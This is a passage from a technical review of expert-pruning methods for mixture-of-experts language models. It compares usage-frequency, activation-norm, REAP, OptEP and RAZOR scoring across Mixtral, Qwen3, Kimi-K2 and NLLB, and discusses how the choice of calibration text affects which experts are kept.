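Recalculating the scores after every round greatly reduced perplexity when half of the base model's experts were removed. With activation norm as the criterion, perplexity was 14.74 when Jaiswal and colleagues chose all the experts to remove at once, and 10.44 when they removed them in rounds without training in between. Training between rounds lowered it further, to 9.76. When they removed only a quarter of the experts, using rounds made little difference (8.56 against 8.53).

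One-shot dropping and gradual dropping with training also picked very different experts. Jaiswal and colleagues show this on a map of the 256 experts and describe the disagreement as significantly high, but they give no count. Two random selections of half the experts would disagree on about half of them, so without a count it is hard to tell how close the two methods' agreement was to chance. Gradual dropping picked largely the same experts with and without training, so the training repaired the model without much changing which experts looked expendable.

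Redundancy probably explains the disagreement. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, point out that two experts may both score highly because they supply the same thing, so that removing either one does little harm but removing both does more. An expert with a low score may supply something no other expert can. A fixed score for each expert, whether based on frequency or anything else, can't capture this dependence on the other experts. Zhang and colleagues found some direct evidence of overlap when they fed the same inputs to every expert in a layer and compared the outputs. In Mixtral's first layer, four of the eight experts had similarity scores above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means equivalent outputs.

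### Lost knowledge or lost instructions

A pruned model can score poorly on a test even if it still has the knowledge being tested. MMLU offers four answers per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. Jaiswal and colleagues' model scored 13.6% after one-shot pruning of 37.5% of its experts. A model that had only lost knowledge could still guess, so this one was probably failing to give answers in the required form.

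Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that pruning mainly damages the ability to follow instructions and leaves much of the model's knowledge and reasoning in place. To test this, they put worked examples into the prompt or fine-tuned the pruned model on instructions, and gave the intact model the same help. Both narrowed the gap considerably. After fine-tuning, models with half of their experts still performed well, and some even beat the intact model on BoolQ and ARC-easy. The worked examples are better evidence than the fine-tuning, which used training questions for the individual tests, more than 63,000 of them for WinoGrande, and could have taught the model the task as well as the form of the answer.

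Dropping the same least-used experts can therefore look mild or disastrous depending on how the test is scored. Lu and colleagues' test software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, so the model can't fail by answering in the wrong form. Tests that require a written answer penalise both wrong answers and answers in the wrong form.

### Choosing experts by task score

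In *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used written answers and replaced reconstruction error with the pruned model's accuracy on the task, which is what an engineer ultimately cares about. They are a different group from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, whose scoring formula appeared in the previous section.

Their method is an evolutionary search that starts with random lists of experts to keep. It scores each list by the pruned model's accuracy on training questions, combines parts of the best lists into new ones, swaps some experts at random, and repeats this 40 times. For most tasks, the layers are divided into four groups, and every layer in a group uses the same choice of experts, which reduces the number of possible lists. An optional second phase merges some of the deleted experts' weights into the remaining experts.

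Liu and colleagues pruned Mixtral 8x7B Instruct separately for each of ten tasks. They collected the usage counts on each task's own training questions and averaged the random baseline over 30 draws. The average scores were:

| Experts kept by | 4 of 8 kept | 2 of 8 kept |
|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Random choice, mean of 30 draws | 44.9 | 24.2 |
| Highest usage frequency | 45.8 | 22.9 |
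| Highest summed gate weight | 37.3 | 23.4 |
| Reconstruction search | 60.5 | 47.0 |
| Evolutionary search, without merging | 70.0 | 59.7 |

The paper reports an average of 24.9 for frequency with two experts kept and 70.3 for the evolutionary search with four kept, but its individual task scores average 22.9 and 70.0.

Across these ten tasks, frequency did about as well as a typical random draw. With four experts kept, it scored more than one standard deviation from the random mean on only two tasks. It was well above the mean on MultiRC, a reading test (74.8 against 49.4), and well below it on RTE (18.1 against 45.1). RTE has two possible answers, so a score of 18.1 again suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. In one example that Liu and colleagues print, the frequency-pruned model correctly replied that it was "not possible to answer" a question, but the scoring program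 marked this wrong because it didn't match the expected wording.

On MMLU, removing experts by frequency did much worse than removing them at random. With six experts kept, frequency scored 35.2, while random removal averaged 53.0 (standard deviation 9.6). With four kept, frequency scored 26.6, while random removal averaged 45.1 (standard deviation 6.1). Liu and colleagues had counted usage on MMLU questions, so a mismatch between web text and exam questions can't explain this. Summed gate weight, which had trailed frequency on the ten tasks with four experts kept, scored slightly above the random mean on MMLU, with 54.3 for six experts kept and 46.7 for four. Lu and colleagues' average gap of 2.3 points is small compared with the standard deviation of 9.6, although written answers probably make the scores vary more.

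Results on five tasks with the larger Mixtral 8x22B were just as erratic. With four experts kept, removing the least-used experts gave an average score of 44.6, compared with 33.4 for random removal. The 44.6 is calculated from the individual scores; the paper prints 30.6. With two experts kept, removing the least-used gave a score of zero on all five tasks, while random removal averaged 15.1.

The evolutionary search found much better sets of experts, and with four experts kept, the model outscored the intact one. On SQuAD, a reading test, the score rose from 53.4 to 75.2 with the remaining experts unchanged. Liu and colleagues think the router may work better when it has fewer experts to choose from. But the search selected for answers that the scoring program marks as correct, and randomly removing half the experts also raised the average SQuAD score, to 58.3, so some of the gain may come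 from better-formatted answers. Sets of four experts that preserve or improve the scores exist for nearly every task, but choosing experts by usage doesn't find them.

### Few experts, used fairly evenly

The most recent comparison, by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, avoids several of the earlier weaknesses. They averaged five runs on the base model and matched the calibration text to each of the two tests, using school mathematics problems for one and short programming problems for the other.

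| Experts removed by | Mathematics, 2 per layer | Mathematics, 4 per layer | Programming, 2 per layer | Programming, 4 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | 47.6 | 47.6 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Lowest usage frequency | 9.0 | 8.8 | 37.5 | 18.7 |
| Random choice | 20.2 | 3.1 | 40.3 | 7.7 |
| Reconstruction search | 25.0 | 12.0 | 43.9 | 28.5 |

On both tests, removing the least-used experts lowered scores more than removing random ones when two experts were removed per layer, but less when four were removed. In mathematics, deleting the two least-used experts in each layer lowered the score from 47.6 to 9.0, and deleting the next two barely lowered it further. One possible explanation is that written mathematics depends on at least one of the two least-used experts, perhaps in a single layer. Frequency pruning would then always delete that expert, while random removal would spare it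 three-quarters of the time when removing two experts per layer and half the time when removing four.

On text like the calibration set, deleting the least-used experts disturbs the fewest selections, by definition. If it still does more harm than deleting the same number of experts at random, each disturbed selection must do more harm on average. So in these runs with two experts removed, the least-used experts seem to have had a larger effect per use than the others, like expert B in the earlier example. With four removed, disturbing fewer selections apparently outweighed this larger effect.

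Frequency also has little room to be useful in Mixtral. *EAC-MoE* (2025) finds that Mixtral spreads its selections more evenly than Phi-3.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE-16B. When experts were skipped during a run, Mixtral's accuracy began to fall noticeably at a threshold of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the other two models. In the formula for the correlation between frequency and total effect, even use makes $\sigma_f$ small, and Jaiswal and colleagues' single removals suggest that $\sigma_e$ is large. If effects per use varied five times as widely as frequencies, the correlation would be only 0.20, even if rarely used experts did not tend to matter more per use.

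Every deletion is also drastic because Mixtral's experts are large. If all pairs of experts were equally common, removing two of the eight would change the computation for 46% of tokens in that layer, and removing four would change it for 79%. *PRIME* describes redundancy as scarce in a model with so few experts per layer. That seems too strong for the tasks on which half of Mixtral's experts suffice, but the experts that can be removed are not reliably the least used.

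An engineer pruning Mixtral doesn't need to count how often each expert is used, because trying every subset of experts in every layer takes an hour or two. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ ways to keep half the experts in a layer of 128, so engineers who prune newer models need either a more efficient search or a score that takes almost as little compute as a count.

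## Scoring experts by the size of their output

An engineer can score experts by the size of their output in the same calibration pass that produces the usage counts. A usage count doesn't include the gate weight or the size of the expert's output. We measure that size by the norm $\lVert E_j(u)\rVert$, the square root of the sum of the output's squared entries. An expert with a gate weight of 0.3 adds a vector of length 3 to the residual stream if its output norm is 10, but a vector of length 0.3 if its output norm is 1. The usage count increases by one in both cases.

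REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning) scores each expert using both its gate weight and the norm of its output. Lasby and colleagues derived this score from a bound on the error that deleting an expert causes.

### A bound on the error from one deletion

Suppose the router selects expert $j$ for a token, and an engineer deletes that expert. The router then selects the next-ranked expert, $r$, and recomputes the gate weights. Write $g$ for the old weights and $g'$ for the new ones, and assume that the weights of the selected experts add up to one, as in Mixtral. The layer's output for this token changes by

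$$\Delta_j = \underbrace{g_j E_j - g'_r E_r}_{\text{substitution}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k}(g_k - g'_k)\,E_k}_{\text{renormalization}},$$

where $k$ runs over the experts that stay selected. Lasby and colleagues set the renormalization term aside because it only rescales outputs that were already in the sum. The substitution term is a difference between two vectors, which can't be longer than their two lengths added together:

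$$\lVert g_j E_j - g'_r E_r\rVert \le g_j\lVert E_j\rVert + g'_r\lVert E_r\rVert.$$

The replacement's weight $g'_r$ is at most $g_j$, and Tseng and colleagues spell out why. Let $S$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the experts that stay, $a$ the exponentiated score of the deleted expert, and $b$ that of its replacement. Then $g_j = a/(S+a)$ and $g'_r = b/(S+b)$. The router ranked the deleted expert higher, so $a \ge b$, and $x/(S+x)$ grows with $x$. Putting $g_j$ in place of $g'_r$ gives

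$$\lVert g_j E_j - g'_r E_r\rVert \le g_j\left(\lVert E_j\rVert + \lVert E_r\rVert\right).$$

In the earlier example with four experts, deleting expert 1 brings in expert 3, with $g_1 = 0.73$ and $g'_3 = 0.27$. If their outputs have norms of 2 and 3, the substitution term is at most $0.73 \times 2 + 0.27 \times 3 = 2.27$, and the final bound is $0.73 \times 5 = 3.65$.

The renormalization term is not small in that example, since expert 2's weight rises from 0.27 to 0.73. But a similar bound covers the whole change. The other experts gain exactly as much weight as the deletion frees, so

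$$\Delta_j = g_j\,(E_j - \bar{E}),$$

where $\bar{E}$ is a weighted average of the outputs that fill the gap (here $0.63E_2 + 0.37E_3$). The change is therefore no longer than $g_j$ times the sum of $\lVert E_j\rVert$ and the largest norm among those other outputs.

The argument requires the router to rank experts by the same scores that set the gate weights. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *RAZOR* that the selection order can differ from the order of the gate weights in models that add a balancing bias before selection. A replacement could then have a larger weight than the expert it replaces, and the bound would no longer hold.

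The replacement varies from token to token, so $\lVert E_r\rVert$ is hard to know in advance. Lasby and colleagues therefore score experts by $g_j\lVert E_j\rVert$ alone. A low score keeps the known part of the bound small, and a small $g_j$ also shrinks the unknown part. The score can be misleading for an expert with a high gate weight and an output close to zero, which effectively shrinks the layer's output for that token. Such an expert scores close to zero, but deleting it changes the layer's output by about $g_j\lVert\bar{E}\rVert$.

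### Two scores for the same two experts

Let $X_j$ be the set of calibration tokens for which the router selects expert $j$. The REAP score is the average over those tokens:

$$S_j^{\text{REAP}} = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{u \in X_j} g_j(u)\,\lVert E_j(u)\rVert.$$

Lasby and colleagues compare it with activation norm, the criterion that did best in the Mixtral experiments of Jaiswal and colleagues. They compute it as a sum without gate weights:

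$$S_j^{\text{norm}} = \sum_{u \in X_j} \lVert E_j(u)\rVert.$$

In the version Jaiswal and colleagues used, the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Here it equals the number of selections multiplied by the mean output norm, so it grows in direct proportion to usage frequency.

Take two invented experts, P and Q, whose gate weights and output norms are the same at every token that uses them:

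| | Expert P | Expert Q |
|---|---|---|
| Selections in 10,000 tokens | 1,000 | 50 |
| Gate weight | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Output norm | 2 | 10 |
| Activation norm | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 50 × 10 = 500 |
| REAP | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

Pruning by frequency or activation norm would delete Q, while pruning by REAP would delete P. The router selects P 20 times as often as Q, so pruning by activation norm would keep Q only if Q's outputs were more than 20 times as large as P's.

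The bound holds for one token at a time, so it does not determine whether to average or sum over the sample. Summing $g_j\lVert E_j\rVert$ over the whole sample gives 200 for P and 100 for Q, which puts P ahead again. The sum is a proxy for an expert's total effect, rather than its effect per use, which REAP approximates. Lasby and colleagues chose the average to avoid deleting specialists that the router rarely selects but that contribute a lot when selected, which is a judgement about what text the pruned model will have to handle.

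### Results on seven models

Lasby and colleagues tested the scores on models with 21 billion to one trillion parameters. They removed the lowest-scoring 25% or 50% of the experts in every layer, without retraining. For the coding tests, they calibrated the five smaller models on 1,024 samples of programming instructions and answers, packed into sequences of 2,048 tokens. For the two largest models, they used 12,228 samples of up to 16,384 tokens, which also included tool calls and records of agents repairing code.

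The table gives the average score on EvalPlus and LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench is a set of 182 more recent programming problems. Results for Mixtral, ERNIE and Qwen3-30B are means over three random seeds. The other models had a single calibration run.

| Model (experts per layer) | Intact | Frequency, 25% removed | Activation norm, 25% | REAP, 25% | Frequency, 50% removed | Activation norm, 50% | REAP, 50% |
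|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (8) | 0.296 | 0.252 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.165 |
| Llama-4-Scout (16) | 0.522 | 0.508 | 0.517 | 0.473 | 0.449 | 0.441 | 0.472 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B (64) | 0.523 | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.512 | 0.348 | 0.364 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (128) | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.452 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (128) | 0.580 | 0.550 | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.308 | 0.487 | 0.515 |
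| Qwen3-Coder-480B (160) | 0.636 | 0.516 | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.619 |
| Kimi-K2 (384) | 0.631 | 0.284 | 0.579 | 0.640 | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.624 |

Deleting the least-used half of the experts left the two largest models almost unable to write working code. When the same number of experts were deleted using REAP, both models scored within 0.02 of their intact versions. The frequency-pruned Kimi-K2 also scored 24.1% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and zero on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Kimi-K2 scored 0.576 on that test when pruned by either activation norm or REAP, slightly above the intact model's 0.554.

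These gaps are far too large for a single calibration run to explain. But they do not show how many of the deleted experts mattered, because a few indispensable ones among the 11,520 removed, half of Kimi-K2's total, could account for the whole collapse. They also do not show that removing experts by frequency is worse than removing them at random, because the comparison includes no random removal.

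Frequency does as well as REAP in some of the milder cases. With a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts removed, the two methods scored 0.553 and 0.551, a difference no larger than the variation between seeds. On mathematics, the same model scored 0.888 under both methods with a quarter removed, and 0.865 under frequency and 0.857 under REAP with half removed. With a quarter of Llama-4-Scout's experts removed, frequency scored 0.508 and REAP 0.473. The whole gap comes from LiveCodeBench, where the REAP-pruned model solved about 14 fewer problems. This result comes from a single run, and REAP scores higher when half the experts are removed.

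### What the count was missing

Unlike a usage count, REAP includes gate weight and output size and leaves out frequency. Activation norm helps separate the effects of these differences because it adds output size but keeps frequency in full. With half the experts removed, activation norm recovered 91% of the coding score that frequency pruning had lost on Qwen3-Coder-480B, 75% on Kimi-K2, 74% on Qwen3-30B and 66% on GLM-4.5-Air. In these four models, the count's main defect was that it left out output size, and keeping frequency in the score did comparatively little harm.

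That conclusion does not extend to the three models with 64 or fewer experts per layer. Activation norm recovered 14% of the loss in Mixtral and 9% in ERNIE, and it did slightly worse than frequency in Llama-4-Scout. REAP recovered 53% in ERNIE, but it differs from activation norm in two ways, and it is impossible to tell from these results which difference helped.

Liu and colleagues, in their study of scoring formulas, varied the ingredients one at a time. Averaging their EvalPlus and LiveCodeBench results, with half the experts removed and programming text for calibration, gives:

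| Score | Includes frequency | Includes gate weight | Includes output size | Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | ERNIE-4.5-21B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | | | | 0.620 | 0.557 |
| Usage frequency | yes | no | no | 0.463 | 0.395 |
| Summed gate weight | yes | yes | no | 0.474 | 0.434 |
| Activation norm | yes | no | yes | 0.577 | 0.403 |
| Summed gate weight × norm | yes | yes | yes | 0.604 | 0.455 |
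| Mean output norm | no | no | yes | 0.598 | 0.465 |
| REAP | no | yes | yes | 0.596 | 0.468 |

Which component is most harmful to leave out of the score depends on the model. In Qwen3-30B, every score that includes output size reaches at least 0.577, while the two that leave it out reach at most 0.474. Including frequency as well makes little difference, and gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 could be chance with so few LiveCodeBench problems. In ERNIE, adding only output size to the count gains almost nothing. Results improve when the score also includes gate weight or leaves out frequency. Gate weight also helped a great deal in Dong and colleagues' test of DeepSeek-R1.

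All the results in the table come from calibration on programming text. With general web text instead, activation norm failed on code as completely as frequency did in Qwen3-30B, while REAP still scored 0.508 with a quarter of the experts removed. Leaving frequency in a score is therefore safe only if the counts come from suitable text.

### Choosing the whole set at once

REAP is now a common point of comparison. The compression library llm-compressor includes it, and *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) uses that implementation on multilingual production tasks. REAP scores each expert separately, whereas Lu and colleagues evaluated whole sets of experts in their reconstruction search on Mixtral. With 128 experts per layer, there are too many sets to try them all.

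Markovic-Voronov and colleagues approximate that search with a method called OptEP. They give each expert a number $z$ between 0 and 1, multiply its router probability by $z$, and let every expert in the layer run. The layer's output then varies smoothly with these numbers, so an optimizer can adjust them to bring the output as close as possible to the original. OptEP then keeps the experts with the largest $z$. During the optimization, each expert's $z$ depends on what the others already contribute, so a redundant expert tends to get a smaller $z$ than one that adds something different.

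Their main version also corrects for frequency. It weights each token by

$$w(u) = \sum_{e \in T(u)} \frac{1}{n_e},$$

where $n_e$ is the number of calibration tokens that use expert $e$. An error on a token that uses rarely selected experts therefore counts for more. This weighting improved accuracy in 16 of 22 settings, by as much as 9 points.

The comparison below shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three seeds. Each method used the same correct solutions by the intact model as calibration text.

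| Model and test | Experts kept of 128 | Random | Frequency | REAP | OptEP | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 64 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| | 48 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 91.9 | 93.5 | 96.4 |
| | 32 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 76.1 | 83.5 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, programming | 96 | 0.0 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 61.4 | 60.6 |
| | 64 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 52.5 | 54.6 | 60.6 |
| | 48 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 48.9 | 60.6 |
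| Qwen3-235B, mathematics | 64 | 0.6 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
| | 48 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 97.6 |
| | 32 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 84.1 | 91.9 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, programming | 96 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| | 64 | 0.0 | 45.5 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 66.7 |
| | 48 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 52.0 | 66.7 |

When at least half the experts remain, REAP stays within about two points of OptEP. At the smallest size in each group, OptEP leads by 7 to 11 points. OptEP also lets engineers adjust the remaining experts' weights afterwards to match the original layer outputs. This raised the result for Qwen3-30B on programming with 48 experts from 48.9 to 53.5, but the gain comes from further training, so it isn't evidence about which experts to keep.

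Pruning by frequency ties for the best result on programming when Qwen3-30B keeps 96 experts, but it fails suddenly as more experts are removed. Qwen3-235B solves 93.2% of the mathematics problems with the 64 most-used experts per layer and 0.3% with the 48 most-used. With REAP, the same cut from 64 to 48 experts lowers the score by only 2.5 points.

In these models, removing experts at random does far worse than removing the least-used ones. With a random quarter of its experts deleted, neither Qwen model can solve any of the programming problems. Usage counts are very informative here, at least with matching calibration text, whereas in Mixtral the least-used experts were no safer to delete than random ones. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) also finds frequency useful as a weight inside a more elaborate pruning method. Multiplying all the router's signals together worked best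 overall, but frequency became the default because it is simpler and effective enough.

Lasby and colleagues measured 23.6% on LiveCodeBench after removing half of Qwen3-30B's experts by frequency, while Markovic-Voronov and colleagues measured 1.9%. Lasby and colleagues had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues apparently left it on, since their calibration text includes the reasoning and their intact model solves twice as many problems as Lasby's. Small errors can accumulate more over a long chain of reasoning, which may explain the much larger drop.

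REAP also fails when it removes enough of the experts. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), REAP cut the reasoning model Ornith-1.5-122B from 256 experts per layer to 64, and the pruned model's replies fell into loops. The paper attributes the loops to the pruning, not to the model file's 2-bit number format.

### Output size is still an observation

REAP scores are computed from gate weights and output norms recorded while running the intact model, without removing any experts. Like a usage count, a REAP score is therefore a prediction about the effect of removal. The norm measures how far an expert's output moves the residual stream, but not whether other experts would move it in the same direction or whether later layers use that change. An expert with a large output can also make the model's predictions worse, and REAP would still keep it.

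Song and Zheng prove with a small example that gate weights and norms cannot identify the least harmful deletion. Suppose three experts have equal weights and output the numbers 8, 3 and 10. The layer's output is their average, 7. Deleting an expert without replacing it moves the average by 0.5 if the expert outputs 8, by 2 if it outputs 3, and by 1.5 if it outputs 10. If the 10 becomes −10, all weights and norms stay the same, but the same three deletions move the average by 3.8, 1.3 and 5.2. A score based on weights and norms would delete the expert that outputs 3 in both cases, although this is the worst choice in the first case and the best in the second.

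Their method, RAZOR, instead calculates the full change $\Delta_j$ for each token. This requires running one extra expert per token, because the same next-ranked expert would replace whichever selected expert was removed. An expert's score is the root mean square of the change over the tokens that use it, so occasional large changes count more than they would in a plain average.

Song and Zheng averaged results over nine tests, including mathematics, programming and tool use. With half its experts removed, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 27.9 when experts were ranked by frequency, 34.5 with REAP and 40.1 with RAZOR, compared with 44.8 for the intact model. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the scores were 50.0, 55.7 and 58.7, compared with 61.6. Across both models and both pruning levels, RAZOR's average score was 2.1 to 5.6 points higher than REAP's, and RAZOR scored higher on every test.

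These gains are surprising given an earlier check by Liu and colleagues. They ranked experts by the exact size of $\Delta_j$ and by $g_j\lVert E_j\rVert$ in four models, and the two rankings mostly agreed on about 95% of the experts to delete. The lowest agreement was about 85%, when deleting a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts. But they summed both quantities over tokens, so both rankings depend on how often each expert is used, which probably explains part of the agreement. And at 85% agreement, the rankings still differ on about five of the 32 experts deleted per layer, which may be enough to matter.

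Even an exact $\Delta_j$ describes only the deletion of one expert from one layer, with the rest of the model intact. In a real pruning run, the next-ranked expert may also be gone, and earlier deletions have already changed the layer's input. Song and Zheng found that a more exact score did not always help. When they added the reweighting of the remaining experts to a simpler version of their score, Qwen3.6's predictions moved 7.1% further from the intact model's with a quarter of the experts removed, and 11.8% further with half removed.

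Tseng and colleagues extended REAP with a term for each pair of experts that the router selects together. They compared five methods on three models with 128 or 256 experts per layer, in 54 combinations of model, calibration text, pruning rate and benchmark. At the highest pruning rates, their method had the best average rank, 1.58, followed by REAP at 2.42. Its largest gain over REAP was 6.1 points, on a test of software repair by agents. Pruning by frequency ranked last in 43 of the 54 combinations.

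## Rarely used experts on which a domain depends

Deleting the least-used experts can remove one that a particular domain (a subject, a language or a kind of text) depends on. The expert may be used often within that domain and appear rarely used only because the calibration set contains little text from it. Or the expert may be rarely used even within the domain, but removing it makes the model much worse on the few tokens that use it.

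To separate the two cases, divide a text sample into domains. Let $\pi_d$ be the share of tokens from domain $d$, and let $f_{i,d}$ and $e_{i,d}$ be the frequency and the effect per use of expert $i$ there. Ignoring effects that spread to other tokens,

$$f_i = \sum_d \pi_d f_{i,d}, \qquad C_i \approx \sum_d \pi_d f_{i,d}\, e_{i,d}.$$

The hypothetical expert B had an overall frequency of 0.5% because it processed a quarter of the tokens in a language that made up 2% of the sample. Counting its uses on text in that language would reveal its importance. Another hypothetical expert, C, has the same effect per use, 0.6 nats, but processes 0.5% of the tokens in every domain. Its total effect is the same as B's, 0.003 nats, but changing the calibration text will not raise its count or protect it from pruning, as it could for B.

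### Pruning a translation model by language

Translation is a convenient test case because the user names the languages in advance. *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina, 2022) pruned a translation model that covers 202 languages. The encoder, which processes the source sentence, and the decoder, which generates the translation, each have six layers with 128 experts each, or 1,536 experts in all. The router selects two experts per token. A pruned model is worth using only if it translates at least as well as a smaller model with 3.3 billion parameters that has the same architecture without the experts.

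Koishekenov and colleagues ran validation sentences through the intact model in all 870 directions between 30 languages and recorded which experts the router selected. For each language pair, they kept 32 of the 128 experts in every layer, without retraining. The table gives average chrF++ scores, which measure how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

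| Experts kept by | chrF++ with 75% removed |
|---|---|
| (intact model) | 35.07 |
| Share of tokens that rank the expert first | 34.64 |
| Share of tokens that rank it first or second | 33.93 |
| First-choice share × mean gate weight | 34.01 |
| First-choice share × gate weight when ranked first | 33.00 |
| First-choice share × exponential of that weight | 34.66 |
| (3.3-billion-parameter model without experts) | 34.06 |

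Pruning by usage frequency in the ordinary sense, which counts both selected experts, did slightly worse than the model without experts, but counting only first choices did almost as well as the best criterion. The best criterion multiplies a count by the exponential of the gate weight. Because the gate weight lies between 0 and 1, its exponential only varies between 1 and 2.7, so this criterion is also mostly a count. Multiplying by the gate weight itself gave the worst result, although weighting by the gate had helped greatly in DeepSeek-R1. Koishekenov and colleagues did not test random removal, so it is unclear how much of the intact model's quality an arbitrary quarter of the experts would have preserved.

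When the number of experts could vary between layers, pruning by the best criterion matched the intact model, with a score of 35.09. The pruned model kept about 56 experts per encoder layer but only eight per decoder layer, and these experts had received roughly 69% of the router's first choices. Within one language pair, then, a few decoder experts account for most of the usage. Because usage is so uneven, counting it is much more informative here than in Mixtral.

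The final test used new sentences in 53 languages and kept only 288 experts, 36 in each encoder layer and 12 in each decoder layer. It also compared counts from one language pair with counts pooled over all pairs. The second measure, spBLEU, compares word pieces instead of characters.

| Experts chosen | chrF++ | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | 36.81 | 19.12 |
| For each language pair | 36.59 | 18.56 |
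| For each source language (encoder) and target language (decoder) | 36.61 | 18.50 |
| Once for all languages | 35.34 | 16.03 |
| (3.3-billion-parameter model without experts) | 35.81 | 17.71 |

All three pruned versions use the same model, scoring formula and number of experts, so the difference between their results comes from pooling. Choosing experts for each pair lowered spBLEU by 3%, while choosing one set for all languages lowered it by 16% and made the pruned model worse than the one without experts. Pruned models sometimes finished a correct translation and then repeated it or added invented sentences. The losses look smaller on chrF++ because it hardly penalises this surplus text. When Koishekenov and colleagues duplicated every sentence in the intact model's English–French output, spBLEU fell by 47% and chrF++ by only 13%.

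When half of the experts remained, one pooled set of 768 could serve every language pair without loss, so the languages compete for experts only when few remain.

Koishekenov and colleagues compared the chosen sets of experts by dividing the number of experts that two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two random quarters of the experts would score about 0.14. In the decoder, sets for the same target language scored 0.55 to 0.87, and sets for different target languages scored 0.13 to 0.39, so some pairs of languages overlapped no more than chance would predict. Encoder sets for different source languages were more alike, at 0.33 to 0.48. Related languages also tended to favour the same decoder experts, with Portuguese, Asturian and French forming one cluster and Russian and Belarusian another. The study did not test translating one language with the experts chosen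 for another.

Many of this model's experts therefore resemble expert B. Counting usage across all languages makes them look dispensable, but counting it within the right language identifies them well enough to remove four-fifths of the other experts.

### Calibration text for mathematics and code

A general-purpose language model has no language label that an engineer can use to predict which experts a request will need, but its experts also differ by subject. Lu and colleagues repeated their reconstruction search on Mixtral with two calibration sets, web text from C4 and competition problems from the MATH dataset. They then tested the pruned models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

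| Experts chosen | GSM8K, 2 removed per layer | GSM8K, 4 removed per layer |
|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | 58.61 | 58.61 |
| At random | 36.39 | 0.68 |
| On web text | 41.02 | 24.87 |
| On competition mathematics | 51.25 | 37.07 |

Pruning two experts per layer lost 17.6 points when calibrated on web text, and calibrating on mathematical text instead recovered 10.2 of those points. The two searches kept identical sets of experts in only four of the 32 layers, compared with about one expected by chance.

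This search did not use frequency, so its result is more direct evidence of contribution than any count could be. An expert that contributes little on web text can contribute a lot on mathematics, but the other experts can apparently learn to replace it. When Lu and colleagues trained both six-expert models on mathematics problems, each scored 79.53 on GSM8K, compared with 81.35 for an intact model with the same training.

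Code is even more sensitive. Qwen3-30B solved no programming problems after Liu, Zhang and colleagues deleted the quarter of its experts that it used least on web text. Lasby and colleagues found that coding accuracy also collapsed under REAP when they calibrated on the C4 web corpus, even though REAP averages over an expert's uses and so does not penalise rarity. An expert that specialises in code may process very few tokens of web text, and those may be ordinary prose, to which it adds little, so its average would not reflect what it contributes to code.

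In their own tests, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B wrote better code after REAP used programming text to choose half of its experts for removal than after REAP used web text to choose a quarter. Dong and colleagues designed EASY-EP, their pruning method for DeepSeek-R1, to account for this effect of the text's domain. It scores experts by gate weight and output size on a few worked examples from the domain where the model will be used.

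### Experts that are rare within mathematics

If domain mixing were the whole problem, an engineer who counted usage on mathematics could safely delete the experts that mathematics rarely uses. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* appears to contradict this. It measures usage in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on about 7,000 mathematics problems and finds it very uneven, with a long tail of experts that the router seldom selects. The deletions, however, were in two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The paper ranks their experts by selection counts on a sample of training data, presumably also mathematical, and reports average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems:

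| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (64 experts, 6 per token) | GPT-OSS-20B (32 experts, 4 per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 79.7 | 77.9 |
| Most-used 75% kept | 69.4 | 64.5 |
| Most-used 50% kept | 60.4 | 37.6 |
| All experts kept, one fewer selected per token | 73.8 | 76.0 |

Deleting the least-used quarter of experts lowered the score by 10.3 points in the first model and 13.4 in the second. The paper concludes that rarely activated experts hold "indispensable domain knowledge". That conclusion is doubtful for DeepSeek-Coder, because running five experts per token instead of six, with none deleted, lowered its score by 5.9 points (last row), more than half the loss from deleting a quarter of the experts. Almost half of the loss from deletion also came from one test, GSM8K, where the score fell from 82.6 to 49.0. It fell to 57.9 when the model used one fewer expert per token. GSM8K problems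 take several steps, so small errors have more chances to spoil an answer. The score on MultiArith, a set of simpler problems, barely changed after the deletion (94.3 to 93.2).

GPT-OSS-20B is better evidence. It lost only 1.9 points when it ran three experts per token instead of four, so general fragility explains little of the 13.4 points it lost when a quarter of its experts were removed.

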